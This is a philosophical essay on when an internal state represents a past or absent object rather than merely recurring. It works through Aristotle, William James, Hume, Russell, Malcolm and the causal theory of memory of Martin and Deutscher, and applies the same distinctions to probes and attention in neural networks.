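# Representation versus mere recurrence: when an internal state stands for a past or absent object

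## The distinction and the terms it needs

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is a state that stands for something and so can be right or wrong about it. A recurrence is another occurrence of the same kind of state, whether or not it stands for anything. The two are easy to confuse when the thing in question is past or out of sight, because all a person, animal or machine then has of the thing is a present state. That state can resemble an earlier one, or even derive from it, without being about anything earlier. Psychologists face this problem in patients with amnesia and in infants who watch a toy disappear, neuroscientists in rodents whose memory cells fire again, and computer scientists in networks that predict video or text.

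### Aristotle's picture

In *On Memory and Reminiscence* (about 350 BC; translated by J. I. Beare for the Oxford edition of 1930), Aristotle supposed that perceiving something stamps an impression in the perceiver, as a seal does, and that the impression fails to form or last where the surface is too fluid or too hard. (Psychologists now use "trace" for the lasting change that an experience leaves and that later helps produce a memory of it.) He then asked how someone can remember an absent thing when only the impression is present. If the person remembers the impression, he isn't remembering anything absent, but it is hard to see how he could remember the thing itself by attending to the impression.

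Aristotle explained remembering by comparing a mental image to a painting. A viewer can see a painted figure of a man named Coriscus simply as a figure, or as a likeness of Coriscus, who is somewhere else. The painting is the same either way. Aristotle thought that a mental image can likewise occur as a mere thought or as a likeness of something perceived before, and that a person remembers only in the second case.

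Aristotle also described how this goes wrong. Sometimes an image left by an earlier perception comes to mind and the person cannot tell whether it is a memory, until he suddenly takes it as relating to something else and recollects that he saw or heard it before. Antipheron of Oreus and other deranged people made the opposite error, speaking of their mere images as facts of their past and believing that they remembered them. The doubter's image does come from an earlier perception, so coming from the past is not enough to make a state a memory. Nor is it enough to take the state as a likeness, since Antipheron did this with images that were likenesses of nothing.

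Grgić and Grgić (2022), in *To See and Hear That Which is Not Present*, trace such failures to an incomplete impression. On their reading, what perception leaves behind has both a content (Coriscus, bald) and an experiential side (having seen him). One person is aware of having seen somebody but cannot say whether it was Coriscus or Callias. Another thinks that Coriscus is bald but only later realises that she once saw this. Aristotle gives this division limited support in his first chapter, where he describes two ways of regarding one image. He comes closer to it in his second chapter, where he requires one inner movement that corresponds to the thing and another that corresponds to its time, and allows that either may occur alone. Sisko, in *Space, time and phantasms in Aristotle*, describes the resulting errors. A person may properly use an image as a copy of an event but place the event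 a week ago when it happened yesterday, or may get the time right but fail to use the image as a copy.

A painting needs somebody to look at it, so comparing a mental image to a painting raises the question of who looks at the image. Adding a second observer inside the head would only raise the same question again. Many present-day accounts explain representation by how a state is used, where Aristotle appealed to how it is looked at. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes representations as internal stand-ins for features of the world and compares them to a map of Toronto. A person who steers by the map uses the information it carries about the streets, while a person who soaks up spilled milk with it uses only the paper. The map is the same in both cases, as the panel was, but the difference now lies in what the map does for its owner. We can also ask what an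 internal state does for a device that has no inner observer.

### Kinds of state and single occurrences

A state recurs when one kind of state occurs several times. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman illustrates the difference between kinds and occurrences with a note to a child that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count kinds and four if we count occurrences. Philosophers call the kinds types and the occurrences tokens. Since "token" also means a piece of text in work on language models, "kind" and "occurrence" are less ambiguous.

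Mental states divide in the same way. Monday's headache and Friday's headache are two occurrences of one kind, and nothing in Friday's refers to Monday's. The American psychologist William James used the comparison of a clock, whose stroke today is not about yesterday's stroke. Recurrence in this sense is unrelated to "recurrent" neural networks, which are named for wiring that feeds a network's activity back into it. It also differs from persistence, in which a state outlasts its cause, so a headache that lasts from Monday to Friday has not recurred.

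Whether a state has recurred depends on how finely one sorts states. Two headaches can differ in strength, and two patterns of activity in a brain or a large network seldom match exactly, so researchers have to choose a measure of similarity and a threshold for it. When they claim that a state recurred, they therefore need to specify in what respect the two states are alike.

Recurrence is easiest to confuse with representation of the past when the recurring state is itself a representation. Someone who thinks of Paris on Monday and again on Friday has two thoughts about Paris, but this does not make Friday's thought about Monday's. Aristotle noticed that the same person may learn or discover the same fact twice. The earlier thought has returned, and it is still about its subject, but the person has not recollected anything. Knowing that a state has recurred therefore does not settle whether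 it stands for nothing, for the same outside thing again, or for the earlier occasion, and evidence for one of these possibilities is not evidence for the others.

### Past and absent

Aristotle wrote of remembering "that which is not present", a phrase that covers both what is absent and what is past. A toy under a cloth is absent because the child can't sense it now, though it still exists and the child could uncover it. Last year's party is past and can't be uncovered. The child can also remember seeing the toy a moment ago, so the two cases differ in what the child's state is about. If someone secretly takes the toy away, a state that stands for the toy as lying under the cloth becomes wrong, but a state that stands for the toy as it was a moment ago stays right.

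*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) illustrates the difference between representation and mere recurrence with edited film of real hands. In one version, a coin lies on an open palm, the hand closes, and the coin is still there when the hand reopens. In another, the coin vanishes from the palm 0.8 seconds before the hand closes, and in a third there is never a coin. Only in the first version does the closed hand contain a coin that a system could represent while it is out of sight. In the second, the coin was in the hand only earlier, so a system that simply carried forward its last input of a coin would be wrong about what the hand now holds.

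Things can also be past in one respect and current in another. Grgić and Grgić point out that someone may remember that Coriscus was bald while he is still bald. On their interpretation, his baldness counts as past because the rememberer perceived it earlier, whether or not it has since ended. Other scholars they discuss, including John Cooper and Julia Annas, hold that for Aristotle the object of memory is one's own earlier act of seeing or learning. Grgić and Grgić reply that we remember Coriscus himself, through our awareness of having seen him. The other view is harder to dismiss for a memory of yesterday's fright, because the fright itself seems to come back to mind. So a past object may be a thing, an event, or an earlier state of the rememberer.

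### The sense of re-occurrence

Aristotle's definition of remembering includes an awareness that what is remembered is past. He wrote that whoever remembers says within himself that he heard or thought this before. In his view, a person can remember something with no idea of when it happened. But he ruled out remembering without being aware of doing so, since remembering as he conceived it "essentially implies consciousness of itself".

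A sense of re-occurrence is whatever marks a present state, for the system that has it, as a return of something earlier. The term can be read functionally or phenomenally. On the functional reading, it is a signal that the system uses. An email program that recognises a message as a duplicate and files it away has such a signal, though nobody supposes that the program feels anything. On the phenomenal reading, it is a feeling, like the familiarity of a face in a crowd. People usually have both together, since they greet the face that feels familiar, and the ordinary word "recognising" covers both.

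Experiments on machines bear directly only on the functional reading. An experimenter can alter a signal inside a network and observe whether the output changes to match. Inferring a feeling from that result requires a further theory about which functions, if any, are accompanied by feelings. A language model's own reports don't settle the question either, because these models learn from human writing full of people describing their inner lives. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which reports tests of the Claude models, therefore claims only "functional" awareness of internal states. When one of these models correctly detected a pattern that experimenters had inserted, it also called the pattern "overly intense", and the paper treats that description as a possible embellishment.

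The definition of representation does not require conscious experience. For Yetman, the standard examples of representation in cognitive science are unconscious, such as the map-like states an animal uses to find its way. Someone who agrees with Aristotle about the word "remember" can accept that an unconscious state stands for something past without calling it a memory.

### Looking inside a network

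An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the values the units take while the network processes an input. A network can therefore keep traces of its training text in the weights and traces of earlier text from the same input in the activations.

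Machine-learning researchers often call any such set of activations a "representation". Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes this weaker sense from the one used in the philosophy of cognitive science, where saying that a system represents something is meant to explain what the system gets right and wrong. In the weaker sense, every network trivially represents its past.

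A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's activations. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), a language model processes a short story about a chest and a key, and the probe has to recover from the activations whether the chest is empty and whether it contains the key. In similar work on video, Xie and Alanwar could read the contents of a closed box from one part of their network for 3.5 seconds, with scores between 0.91 and 1.00.

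Success of this kind shows that the activations carry information, in the way that, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. Information has an exact measure here. If H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) the uncertainty that remains once one knows Y, then the information that X and Y carry about each other is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

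If an experimenter puts a toy under a cloth on a random half of trials, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the toy is there. An internal state that always matches the toy's presence carries the whole bit. A state that is wrong on 10% of trials with the toy and 10% of trials without it carries about 0.53 of a bit, and one that varies independently of the toy carries no information about it. This measure doesn't show whether the system uses the information. A researcher's probe may detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

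Attention is the step by which a language model reads from earlier positions in its text. At each position, the model computes activations and, from them, three lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. To update the current position, it scores every position so far by comparing that position's key with the current query. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, uses them to take a weighted average of the values, and adds the result to the current activations. In the usual design for generating text, the keys and values of earlier positions stay as the model first computed them, so attention gives the current computation access to earlier results. This access does not establish whether anything marks the retrieved material as earlier.

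### Five questions

The same five questions can be put to a clock, a patient, a rodent or a network:

1. Does the same state recur? The answer should name the respect in which the two occurrences are alike.
2. Does the state carry information about the past or absent thing?
3. Does the system use that information, so that what it does depends on it?
4. Can the state be wrong about the thing?
5. Does anything mark the thing as past, absent or repeated, for the system itself and not only for an observer?

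Philosophers disagree about how many of these criteria a representation must satisfy. For example, Harding includes the possibility of error, while Yetman leaves it out.

The answers combine oddly in Antipheron's case. Aristotle does not say whether his images recurred. They carried no information about the events he described, because those events never happened. He therefore had no such information to use, though he certainly used the images when he told people about his past. He was wrong about that past, but he experienced his images as things that had happened before, which is the one feature the doubter's genuine traces lacked.

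## William James's striking clock: why repetition is not memory

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argued that remembering an event takes more than having an image of it again. He defined memory proper as knowledge of something we have not been thinking about in the meantime, together with an awareness that we have thought of it or experienced it before. Many nineteenth-century writers assumed that the image was enough, and James cited the English philosopher Herbert Spencer as an example.

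James requires that a remembered event has been out of mind in the meantime, so an impression that merely persists is not a memory. The physiologist Sigmund Exner had noticed that a person absorbed in work may miss the striking of a clock and yet count the strokes once it has stopped. James did not regard this as recollection, because the sound had never left the person's mind.

### A second event like the first

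James argued that reviving an image or copy of a past event is not enough to remember it, though he granted that remembering seems to begin that way. In his view, the revival is a new event that has only its likeness in common with the original, and likeness does not make one event aware of another. A clock strikes today as it struck yesterday, and rain runs through a gutter this week as it did last week, but today's stroke is not aware of yesterday's, and this week's stream does not remember last week's.

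James argued that the mere recurrence of a sensation, like that of a clock stroke or water in a gutter, involves no memory of earlier occurrences, even though sensations are mental and not physical. In his view each occurrence is a separate event, "snug in its own skin". He concluded that an image needs something further before it can stand for a past original.

Two observations elsewhere in his chapter support this answer better than the clock does. First, feelings can return after long stimulation. When someone goes skating after years without practice, the feelings in the muscles come back all through the night, and a person who has worn a thread round a finger may go on feeling it long after taking it off. An earlier experience causes these mental states, yet the person feels a thread on the finger now. Second, a man who remembers winding his watch and a man who remembers not winding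 it both have an image of winding it. James thought that the image feels fused with its past date and place in the first man and stays apart from them in the second. Whether or not he described the feeling correctly, the image cannot account for the difference, because both men have it.

James overstated his case when he wrote that the second event has "absolutely no connection" with the first apart from resemblance. He himself noted that each shower wears the gutter deeper, so the gutter's depth is a record of past rain. Many old striking clocks also contain a record. A notched wheel advances at every striking and sets how many strokes come next, so the clock strikes four because it last struck three.

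The five questions have mixed answers for a clock of this kind. The strokes recur, since they sound alike. The position of the wheel carries information about the last striking, and the clock uses that information only in the sense that the number of strokes depends on it. If someone blocks the striking at four o'clock, the clock will strike four when the hands show five. We would call this a mistake about the hour, but only because we use the strokes to tell the time. Nothing the clock does counts as a mistake about its earlier strokes, and nothing in it marks a stroke as a repetition. James's conclusion therefore holds even when the past leaves a record that affects what happens next.

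### Reference to the past, ownership and belief

James also required that the person think of the event as past. He held that we directly sense pastness only across a few seconds. We think of more distant times through names such as "last week" or "1850", or through things that happened then, such as attending a certain school. We therefore place an event at a past time by thinking of it together with the names and events that belong to that time.

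To remember an event, a person must place it in their own past, with the "warmth and intimacy" that James ascribed to all the experiences we regard as ours. Thinking of it as past is not enough, since anyone can think of the battle of Waterloo as taking place in 1815. James quoted James Mill, who had a lively recollection of Polyphemus's cave in the *Odyssey*. The cave is fictional, but Mill correctly remembered having thought of it before.

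Finally, the person must believe that the event happened. James thought a remembered past and an imagined one may otherwise be alike. He described the object of memory as something imagined in the past "to which the emotion of belief adheres". Because we also believe or disbelieve what we perceive and infer, he saw no need for a special faculty of memory.

Of James's conditions, only reference to the past bears directly on whether a state represents something earlier. He held that an image needs it to stand for a past original, and he added ownership and belief to define memory. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting them all. A woman may have an image of a kitchen and wonder whether she knew it as a child. The image can be right or wrong about her past even while she suspends judgement. The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher later imagined a similar case, in which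 a painter believes he has invented a scene that actually comes from his childhood. Some psychologists still reserve the word "memory" for something close to James's full set of conditions. In *What memory is*, Klein argues that an act of memory entails a direct feeling of reacquaintance with one's past, and that the usual definition, which covers anything we encode, store and retrieve, is far too broad.

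Belief does not separate true memories from false ones. Antipheron, in Aristotle's example, believed firmly in a past that had never happened.

### Maudsley's modified nerve

James also disagreed with the English psychiatrist Henry Maudsley about what happens in the brain. In *The Physiology of Mind* (1876), Maudsley wrote that when an idea returns, the same nervous current runs again and the person is also conscious that it is a reproduction. To explain this extra consciousness, he suggested that the first activity leaves an after-effect, which disposes the circuit to repeat the same action, and that this disposition appears in consciousness as recognition. To make this plausible, he imagined that the nerve elements were conscious. When they repeated their first action, its after-effects would be added, and he found it hard to conceive that they would fail to recognise it.

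James replied that two excitations of the same nerves are just two excitations, each with its own consciousness. An after-effect of the first might make the next one smoother and quicker, and perhaps less conscious, but could not make that excitation refer to the past. Rain runs more easily through a worn gutter, but this does not put it in contact with earlier rain. Maudsley's conscious nerve elements do not help him, because he assumes that they can recognise their own past activity, which is the ability he set out to explain.

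Still, a changed nerve does respond differently, and a brain could use the difference. James came close to conceding this in a footnote, where he wrote that a nervous process runs differently along an old course than when it is cutting a new one. If so, a brain could use ease of processing as a sign that it has met something before, which would be a functional sense of re-occurrence. But a clear, simple picture may be easy to process the first time anyone sees it. Ease indicates an earlier encounter only for a system that treats it as a sign of one. Maudsley's after-effect could therefore supply a signal, but James was right that it does not by itself supply the reference to the past.

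### Cue, event and setting

James looked for the physical basis of memory in the connections between groups of nerve cells. He used *n* for a past event, *o* for its setting and *m* for the present thought that brings it to mind. The setting includes the date, the surroundings, the presence of oneself and the feeling of warmth and intimacy. M, N and O are the nerve centres that are active when the person thinks of *m*, *n* and *o*, and paths worn by habit connect them:

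M → N → O

The path from M to N explains why the event comes to mind at this moment. James Mill gave the example of a man who ties a knot in his handkerchief so that seeing it will remind him of an errand. The path from N to O brings back the setting, which, according to James, makes the result a memory rather than mere imagination. On this scheme, retaining an event means only that the paths exist, not that an unconscious idea is stored. Recall happens when excitement runs along the paths.

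James illustrated the scheme with a visit to a friend's room. He sees a painting on the wall and has a strange sense of having seen it before, though he cannot tell when or how. Then he realises that it copies part of a Fra Angelico painting he remembers seeing in the Academy at Florence. The painting in the room has excited N, the tract that the original excited years ago. James insisted that the memory arises because other tracts are active along with N, not because N's excitement is repeated. Some of these tracts sustain his awareness of the friend's room, others sustain the image of the Academy and of his visit there, and others make him think dimly of the years between. The result is the thought that he, now standing before this picture, once stood in Florence looking at its original.

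Before he thought of the Academy, James had only a feeling of familiarity. He supposed this feeling arose because the setting was just beginning to come back to him, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. He explained déjà vu in the same way, because he had often traced his own experiences of it to an indistinct memory that brought back only some of the past circumstances. Familiarity without recollection can also result from meeting a thing too often. We have heard the voices of the people we live with in so many settings that we recognise the speaker without remembering any particular occasion.

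One of James's own experiences fits his scheme less well. When he returned to a slaughterhouse after many years, the noise, the smell and one worker's face gave him an overpowering sense of identification, although almost nothing from outside the scene came to mind. His explanation was that the parts of the scene had revived one another, the face recalling the walls and the walls recalling the groaning animals. But he had told Maudsley that the basis of memory must be "something extrinsic" to N. If the parts of an event can serve as each other's setting, much of O lies inside N, and it becomes hard to distinguish exciting N again from exciting O.

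### Is the setting only more re-excitation?

The slaughterhouse example raises a more general difficulty. O, like N, consists of nerve tissue that was active before. If exciting N again yields only a second event like the first, then exciting N and O together ought to yield only a larger second event. A clock that repeated yesterday's chime and its accompanying tune would reproduce more of yesterday but be no closer to remembering it. James observed that someone who revived an event without any associates would dream of undergoing it for the first time. Yet a person could also dream of the whole visit to Florence, including the building and the other visitors, as though it were happening for the first time.

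James could answer that recall never reproduces only the earlier state. When he remembers the Academy, he is also aware of his friend's room, and he held that an event and its recall excite partly different brain tracts. He quoted the eighteenth-century German philosopher Christian Wolff, who described seeing a man called Mevius in a temple and later in Titus's house. In the house, we perceive Mevius in one setting while imagining him in another, and Wolff thought this is why we are conscious of having seen him before. But a daydreamer can also look at a friend across a table and picture him on a mountain, so the mismatch can distinguish two scenes without marking either as earlier.

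A better answer depends on what the added thoughts are about. Besides extra sights and sounds, the setting includes thoughts of dates, of oneself and of the time that has passed. James also required the person to grasp the event and its setting as a single object, because a series of separate thoughts would not relate the event to its setting. On this view, the image of the painting refers to the past because the person thinks of the painting together with things that are already past for him. This explains how one more item can join the remembered past, but not how the thought of the visit, or of the year 1850, came to refer to the past.

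### The specious present

In his chapter on the perception of time, James argued that we sense a short stretch of the past directly. He called this stretch the specious present, a term he took from E. R. Clay. A person listening to a bar of a song seems to hear all its notes as present, although most of them are over. Dietze, a pupil of the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, had tested how many strokes of sound people could grasp as a whole without counting. The limit was forty, when the strokes were between 0.18 and 0.3 seconds apart and listeners heard them in groups of five or eight. James multiplied forty by 0.3 and took the result, 12 seconds, as the longest stretch of sound that we can sense distinctly at once. He thought that the specious present as a whole, with its vague edges, probably lasts no more than a minute.

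Within this stretch, old experiences fade while new ones arrive. If the present thought is of A, B, C and D, the next is of B, C, D and E. James supposed that the underlying brain processes overlap, so that one is still fading when another is at full strength, and that we feel this overlap as duration. He thought the feeling needed a present cause of this kind because, as he put it, "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". The clock's strokes follow one another, but nothing in a stroke marks it as coming after another. A listener who hears the fourth stroke as following the third must have both in mind together.

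We think of longer times by extending this experience. For James, to think of something as past is to think of it among the things that now feel just past, or in their direction. The clock's last stroke feels just past, and the visit to Florence lies much further in the same direction.

This gives the notion of the past a source, so the setting no longer has to get its reference from another setting, but the explanation is still incomplete. James pointed out that if he thinks of the Creation, the Christian era and the battle of Waterloo within a few seconds, his specious present contains three acts of thinking and none of those events. A recalled event does not have the felt quality of being just past. The person has to place it in the past by thinking, and the excitation of O does not explain how. It is also unclear why a fading process should feel earlier and not merely fainter, since we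 hear a loud note and a soft one played together as a chord, not a sequence. James wrote that he did not pretend to say why overlapping brain processes give rise to a sense of time.

James also showed that the sense of time can be mistaken. He imagined God creating a man as an adult, with fading processes in his brain just like those in an ordinary brain. In the first instant of his life, the man would feel that he had already existed for a little while. A representation should be able to be wrong, and this feeling of pastness can be. But because the feeling depends only on the brain's present state, it cannot by itself connect a memory to the event that caused it. The paths in James's scheme could do this better, because the original experience helped to form them. But he used them to explain why people remember, not to determine which event a memory is about.

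At the end of his chapter on memory, James answered a similar challenge from the psychologist George Trumbull Ladd. Ladd held that some states of mind purport to stand for past experiences, and that no brain process could ever explain this. James replied that it is no stranger for one brain process to let him remember writing than for another to let him feel himself writing now, and that both are part of the same mystery of how brains give rise to knowledge. This is a fair reply to Ladd, who had singled out memory as specially mysterious. But James also conceded that M, N and O are conditions under which people remember, and that he could not explain why they should produce a reference to the past.

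Many present-day philosophers would look for the missing part in what O's activity allows a person to do. James can tell his friend where the original hangs, and if he wants to see it again, he will go to Florence. If his memory is wrong, he will go to the wrong place. James's scheme is compatible with this kind of explanation, though he did not offer one.

### Hume's lively ideas

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had earlier proposed a much simpler mark of memory. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he held that ideas are copies of earlier sensations and feelings, which he called impressions, and that ideas of memory are more forceful and lively than those of imagination. He wanted a mark we can find in the idea itself, because nobody can bring back the past impression to compare with it. He accepted that this mark may mislead. A memory can fade until it seems imagined, and liars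 who tell a story often enough may come to remember it. Repetition makes the liar's story lively, so by Hume's criterion mere recurrence can turn an invention into something the liar cannot tell from a memory.

Thomas Reid ridiculed Hume's criterion of liveliness in his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). A man who knocks his head hard against a wall has an impression. On Hume's account, he ought to be remembering if he repeats the knock more gently, and imagining if he barely touches the wall. A defender of Hume who replies that a gentle knock produces a new impression and not an idea must find some difference between the two other than liveliness, which Hume had used to distinguish them. The strength of a state is a fact about the present, and Hume does not explain how it could direct the mind to anything earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of Hume's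 editors, who wrote that nearly all commentators notice how unsatisfactory his account of memory is, and that nearly all other philosophers share the fault.

### Marshall and Sidis on what comes back

The American psychologist Henry Rutgers Marshall, in "Presentation and Representation" (*Mind*, 1906), denied that any presentation returns. A presentation is what someone has directly before the mind, for example in perceiving a sunset. If Marshall was right, remembering the sunset is an entirely new state, whereas Hume's talk of copies and Maudsley's of reproduction made it sound as though the earlier state itself comes back. James also treated every revival as a second event. Marshall's view still allows for recurrence, since each stroke of a clock is also new and yet of the same kind as the last, but it undermines the idea that a memory refers to the past because it is a piece of the past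 that has come back.

Boris Sidis, who had studied under James, gave recognition a larger role. In *The Foundations of Normal and Abnormal Psychology*, Sidis (1914) held that the image of a table refers to the table as someone perceived it, not directly to the table, so to have the image is to cognise the table again, or re-cognise it. He called recognition the "sine qua non" of representation and added that a representation must have "a glow of pastness about it".

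Sidis also distinguished recurrence from recognition. He believed that a state may recur in the simplest creatures without changing them, while in somewhat more developed animals each repetition alters their structure and functioning. He called this organic memory, though he thought that these animals recognise nothing. Certain states in mental illness likewise recur without recognition. He concluded that recognitive experiences are only a subset of recurrent ones. This may seem to conflict with his view that we can represent an experience without its actually recurring. The two views are consistent if he means that the same object comes before the mind again without the original sensations.

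Sidis's claim that all representation needs recognition is harder to accept. He valued representation because it lets an animal try out actions before performing them. A person who sees a stick can imagine leaning on it, fighting with it or knocking down apples with it. His image stands for something he might do, and he does not have to regard it as a return of anything. It is also not obvious that a child who reaches for a toy under a cloth has to think of the toy as seen before. Sidis did allow for recognition with little or no element of time, as when we recognise something simply as a table, and he called this generic recognition. But if generic recognition is enough for representation, a feeling of pastness is not essential to it. His claim is more plausible for a state that represents something as past than for one that represents something as merely out of sight.

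Sidis quoted James on déjà vu to support his own view, but they disagreed about the explanation. James attributed the feeling of familiarity to associated ideas that are just becoming active. Sidis thought recognition could not be reduced to anything simpler, and that familiarity was a vague form of it. He therefore had no answer to James's question to Maudsley about how a repeated state comes to include the awareness that it is a repetition.

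### Russell's feelings of belief

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell once thought that in memory we are directly acquainted with the past. *Russell on Memory* describes this early view, on which a person who remembers the taste of coffee is acquainted with the past taste itself. By 1921 Russell had given up this view. He argued that everything in a memory-belief happens now, and that the world could logically have begun five minutes ago, with people who remember a past that never happened. They would be mistaken about their whole lives, not just a few seconds like James's newly made man. Russell did not take this possibility seriously, but used it to show that an analysis of remembering must find all its ingredients in the present.

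Russell found that memory involves an image, a belief and two sorts of feeling. A feeling of familiarity leads us to trust an image, and feelings of pastness help us place it in time. He denied that we trust images because they are vivid, since a tired person may picture a friend's face clearly but horribly distorted, and will not trust the image. But familiarity alone doesn't give us knowledge of the past. A horse may feel it on returning to its stable, but would need something more to judge that it had been there before. Russell was more cautious than Sidis, who supposed, from how glad Ulysses's dog was to see its master again, that the dog had a dim sense of pastness.

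Habit does not provide the missing knowledge either. In *Matter and Memory*, Bergson distinguished two forms in which the past survives, motor mechanisms and independent recollections, and Russell adopted the distinction. A man who can recite a poem has acquired a habit, but his reciting does not show that he remembers any occasion when he read it. Russell observed that a gramophone with suitable records could relate the incidents of its own past. It would do much more than James's clock, because its sounds would describe earlier events, but the description would have meaning only for its listeners.

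Russell's most distinctive proposal was that the reference to the past lies in the feeling of belief that accompanies an image. After a flash of lightning, a person may have an image of thunder and feel that it will happen. Later the person may have the same image and feel that it did happen. For James, by contrast, the pastness came from the other things the person thinks about together with the event. Russell's version deals better with a memory that has no date or place attached, because the person can simply believe that this occurred. But it doesn't explain what makes one feeling concern the past and another the future. Reid's complaint against Hume could also be raised against Russell, since both feelings exist now and only one is supposed to refer to the past. Russell thought his analysis was probably very faulty, and he did not know how to improve it.

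### Malcolm and the inner copy

In *Memory as Direct Awareness of the Past* (1975), the American philosopher Norman Malcolm questioned the assumption that remembering requires a picture or copy in the mind. He attributed this "representative theory of memory" to Aristotle, James and Russell. He observed that philosophers who assume a copy then need to add feelings to it: pastness to distinguish it from an image of something expected, familiarity to assure the person that the event occurred, and warmth and intimacy to assure him that he witnessed it. If remembering needs no copy, these feelings have nothing to accompany.

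Malcolm's description is a little unfair to James. James wrote that memory would seem to involve an image or copy, but he noted that this need not be so when we recall the past through words or concepts. On the next page he denied that the image exists as a separate idea. His clock argument does not depend on images either, because whatever happens in people when they remember, the fact that it has happened before would not make it a memory.

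Everyday remembering counts against the claim that a copy is always necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people remember how to play chess, the date of Descartes's death and to feed the cat at night, and it is not obvious that they must picture anything to do so. Malcolm thought it correct to say that someone remembers tomorrow's picnic. A reviewer of his later book on memory, in *Book Reviews*, found this needlessly obscure, but noted that Malcolm did not deny that people remember only what has entered their past experience. Someone who remembers tomorrow's picnic learned of it earlier, so the past source of a memory can differ from what the memory is about.

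Remembering may still involve representation in the sense defined earlier, which does not require a picture. A state that carries information about the picnic and leads the woman to pack a basket may meet that definition even if she pictures nothing. To exclude such a state, Malcolm would have to object to more than pictures. According to the same reviewer he did, since he also rejected the idea that a memory contains a representation of past experience.

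Some philosophers still hold that memory makes us directly aware of the past. Aranyosi (2020), in *Preteriception*, models memory on perception and calls it past-perception. Defenders of such a view don't have to explain how a present copy comes to refer to an earlier event, because they hold that no copy stands between the person and the event. Mistaken memories are difficult for them to explain. A man may seem to remember locking a door that he left open, and his state may feel no different to him from a true memory. Since there was no locking for him to be aware of, a direct account has to explain what he is aware of instead.

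## The painter and the amnesic patients: is a sense of re-occurrence required?

In "Remembering" (1966), C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher imagined a painter who is asked to paint a made-up scene. He paints a farmyard in detail, including the shape and colour of the house and the clothes people are wearing, and believes he has invented it all. His parents recognise it as a farm he saw just once, in childhood. Martin and Deutscher concluded that he is remembering the farm, because they could see no other explanation for such a close likeness.

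If they are right, people can remember things with no sense of having met them before. James would have objected, because he thought remembering involves belief and placing what is remembered in one's own past, and Sidis held that all representation involves recognition. The example bears on two claims that are easy to confuse. The stronger is that a state without a sense of re-occurrence is not about anything past. The weaker is that such a state may be about something past but does not present it as past.

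### The causal theory of memory

Martin and Deutscher did not want to explain remembering by an inner image that a person inspects for signs of age, so they looked at what produces a memory. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote the three conditions that Martin and Deutscher considered necessary and jointly sufficient. In simpler words, a person remembers something if:

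1. The person represents it now, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. The person observed it or, if it was something private such as an itch, had it.
3. The person's experience of it produced a state, or a series of states, that finally helped to produce the present representation.

None of these conditions involves a feeling. Robins (2016) explains in *Representing the past* that Martin and Deutscher refused to rely on the feeling of remembering because people often have it when they are wrong, and sometimes disown accurate representations of their past.

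The third condition needs more detail, because an experience can help cause an accurate account of it even when the person doesn't remember it. For example, Kent has an accident and tells Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray later tells him what happened. Kent can now describe the first accident correctly, and his experience of it helped cause his description, because Gray learned the story from him. But Kent has only relearned the story. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher required that the original experience produce the internal state that a prompt later activates, whereas Kent's state was produced by Gray's report.

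Martin and Deutscher could not exclude relearning just by limiting how much help a person receives, because they thought that someone may truly remember even when the prompt contains every detail he could give. They also did not exclude it by requiring the causal chain to stay inside the body. They described a student who can't remember a formula from a chemistry book, burns it into his palm with a hot needle, and reads it by touch in the examination. The chain never leaves his body, yet he doesn't remember what he read in the book. They also imagined creatures who can remember only while connected to metal boxes that they receive at birth. Martin and Deutscher thought that these creatures remember as we do, since they don't consult the boxes the way the student consults his palm.

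Martin and Deutscher used one more case to work out what the lasting state must be like. They imagined a hypnotist at a birthday party who leaves a guest disposed to accept whatever she hears. When someone later describes the party to her accurately, she gives an accurate account of it because of a state produced at the party. But she would have accepted a false description just as readily. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the state to be a "structural analogue" of the remembered thing, to the extent that the person can represent that thing accurately. They admitted that they were relying on metaphor. The groove of a gramophone record gives some idea of what they meant, because a different sound would have cut a different groove. The guest's suggestibility does not vary in this way with what happened at the party.

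Sven Bernecker, who defends a later causal theory, objects that neither the world nor the mind divides into parts in a single natural way, so it is unclear what the trace should mirror. Robins thinks the theory can drop the analogue and require only that the state represent the event. The guest's suggestibility fails this test too, since it is only a readiness to agree. But the revised condition assumes that a state can represent a past event, and Robins leaves that to a general theory of representation. This is reasonable in a theory of memory, but the causal theory alone doesn't explain what makes a state about something past.

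### Is the painter's picture about the farm?

The painter appears to meet all of Martin and Deutscher's conditions, but Hoerl (2014), in *Remembering events and remembering looks*, denies that the painter remembers seeing the farm. Anyone who imagines the Mona Lisa on a living-room wall must remember what it looks like, and must have seen it or a reproduction, but need not recall any occasion of seeing it. In Hoerl's view, the painter likewise knows what farmyards and country clothes look like. The painter has to give them some definite form, and the childhood scene influences his choices without his noticing.

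Hoerl also raises a dilemma about Martin and Deutscher's stipulation that the painter saw the farm only once. If they require this of every memory of an event, they exclude a man who used to live in Paris and recalls his visits to the Mona Lisa but can't tell one from another. If they drop the requirement, almost any visual imagining becomes a memory of past events, because it draws on things the person has seen. This may be less damaging than Hoerl thinks. The painting matches one farm in many details, whereas an ordinary imagined farmyard may match no farm in particular, and Martin and Deutscher could count only the first as a memory. They would still have to say how close the match must be, and Sutton and Windhorst doubt that this limit can be set clearly, since people partly reconstruct what they remember.

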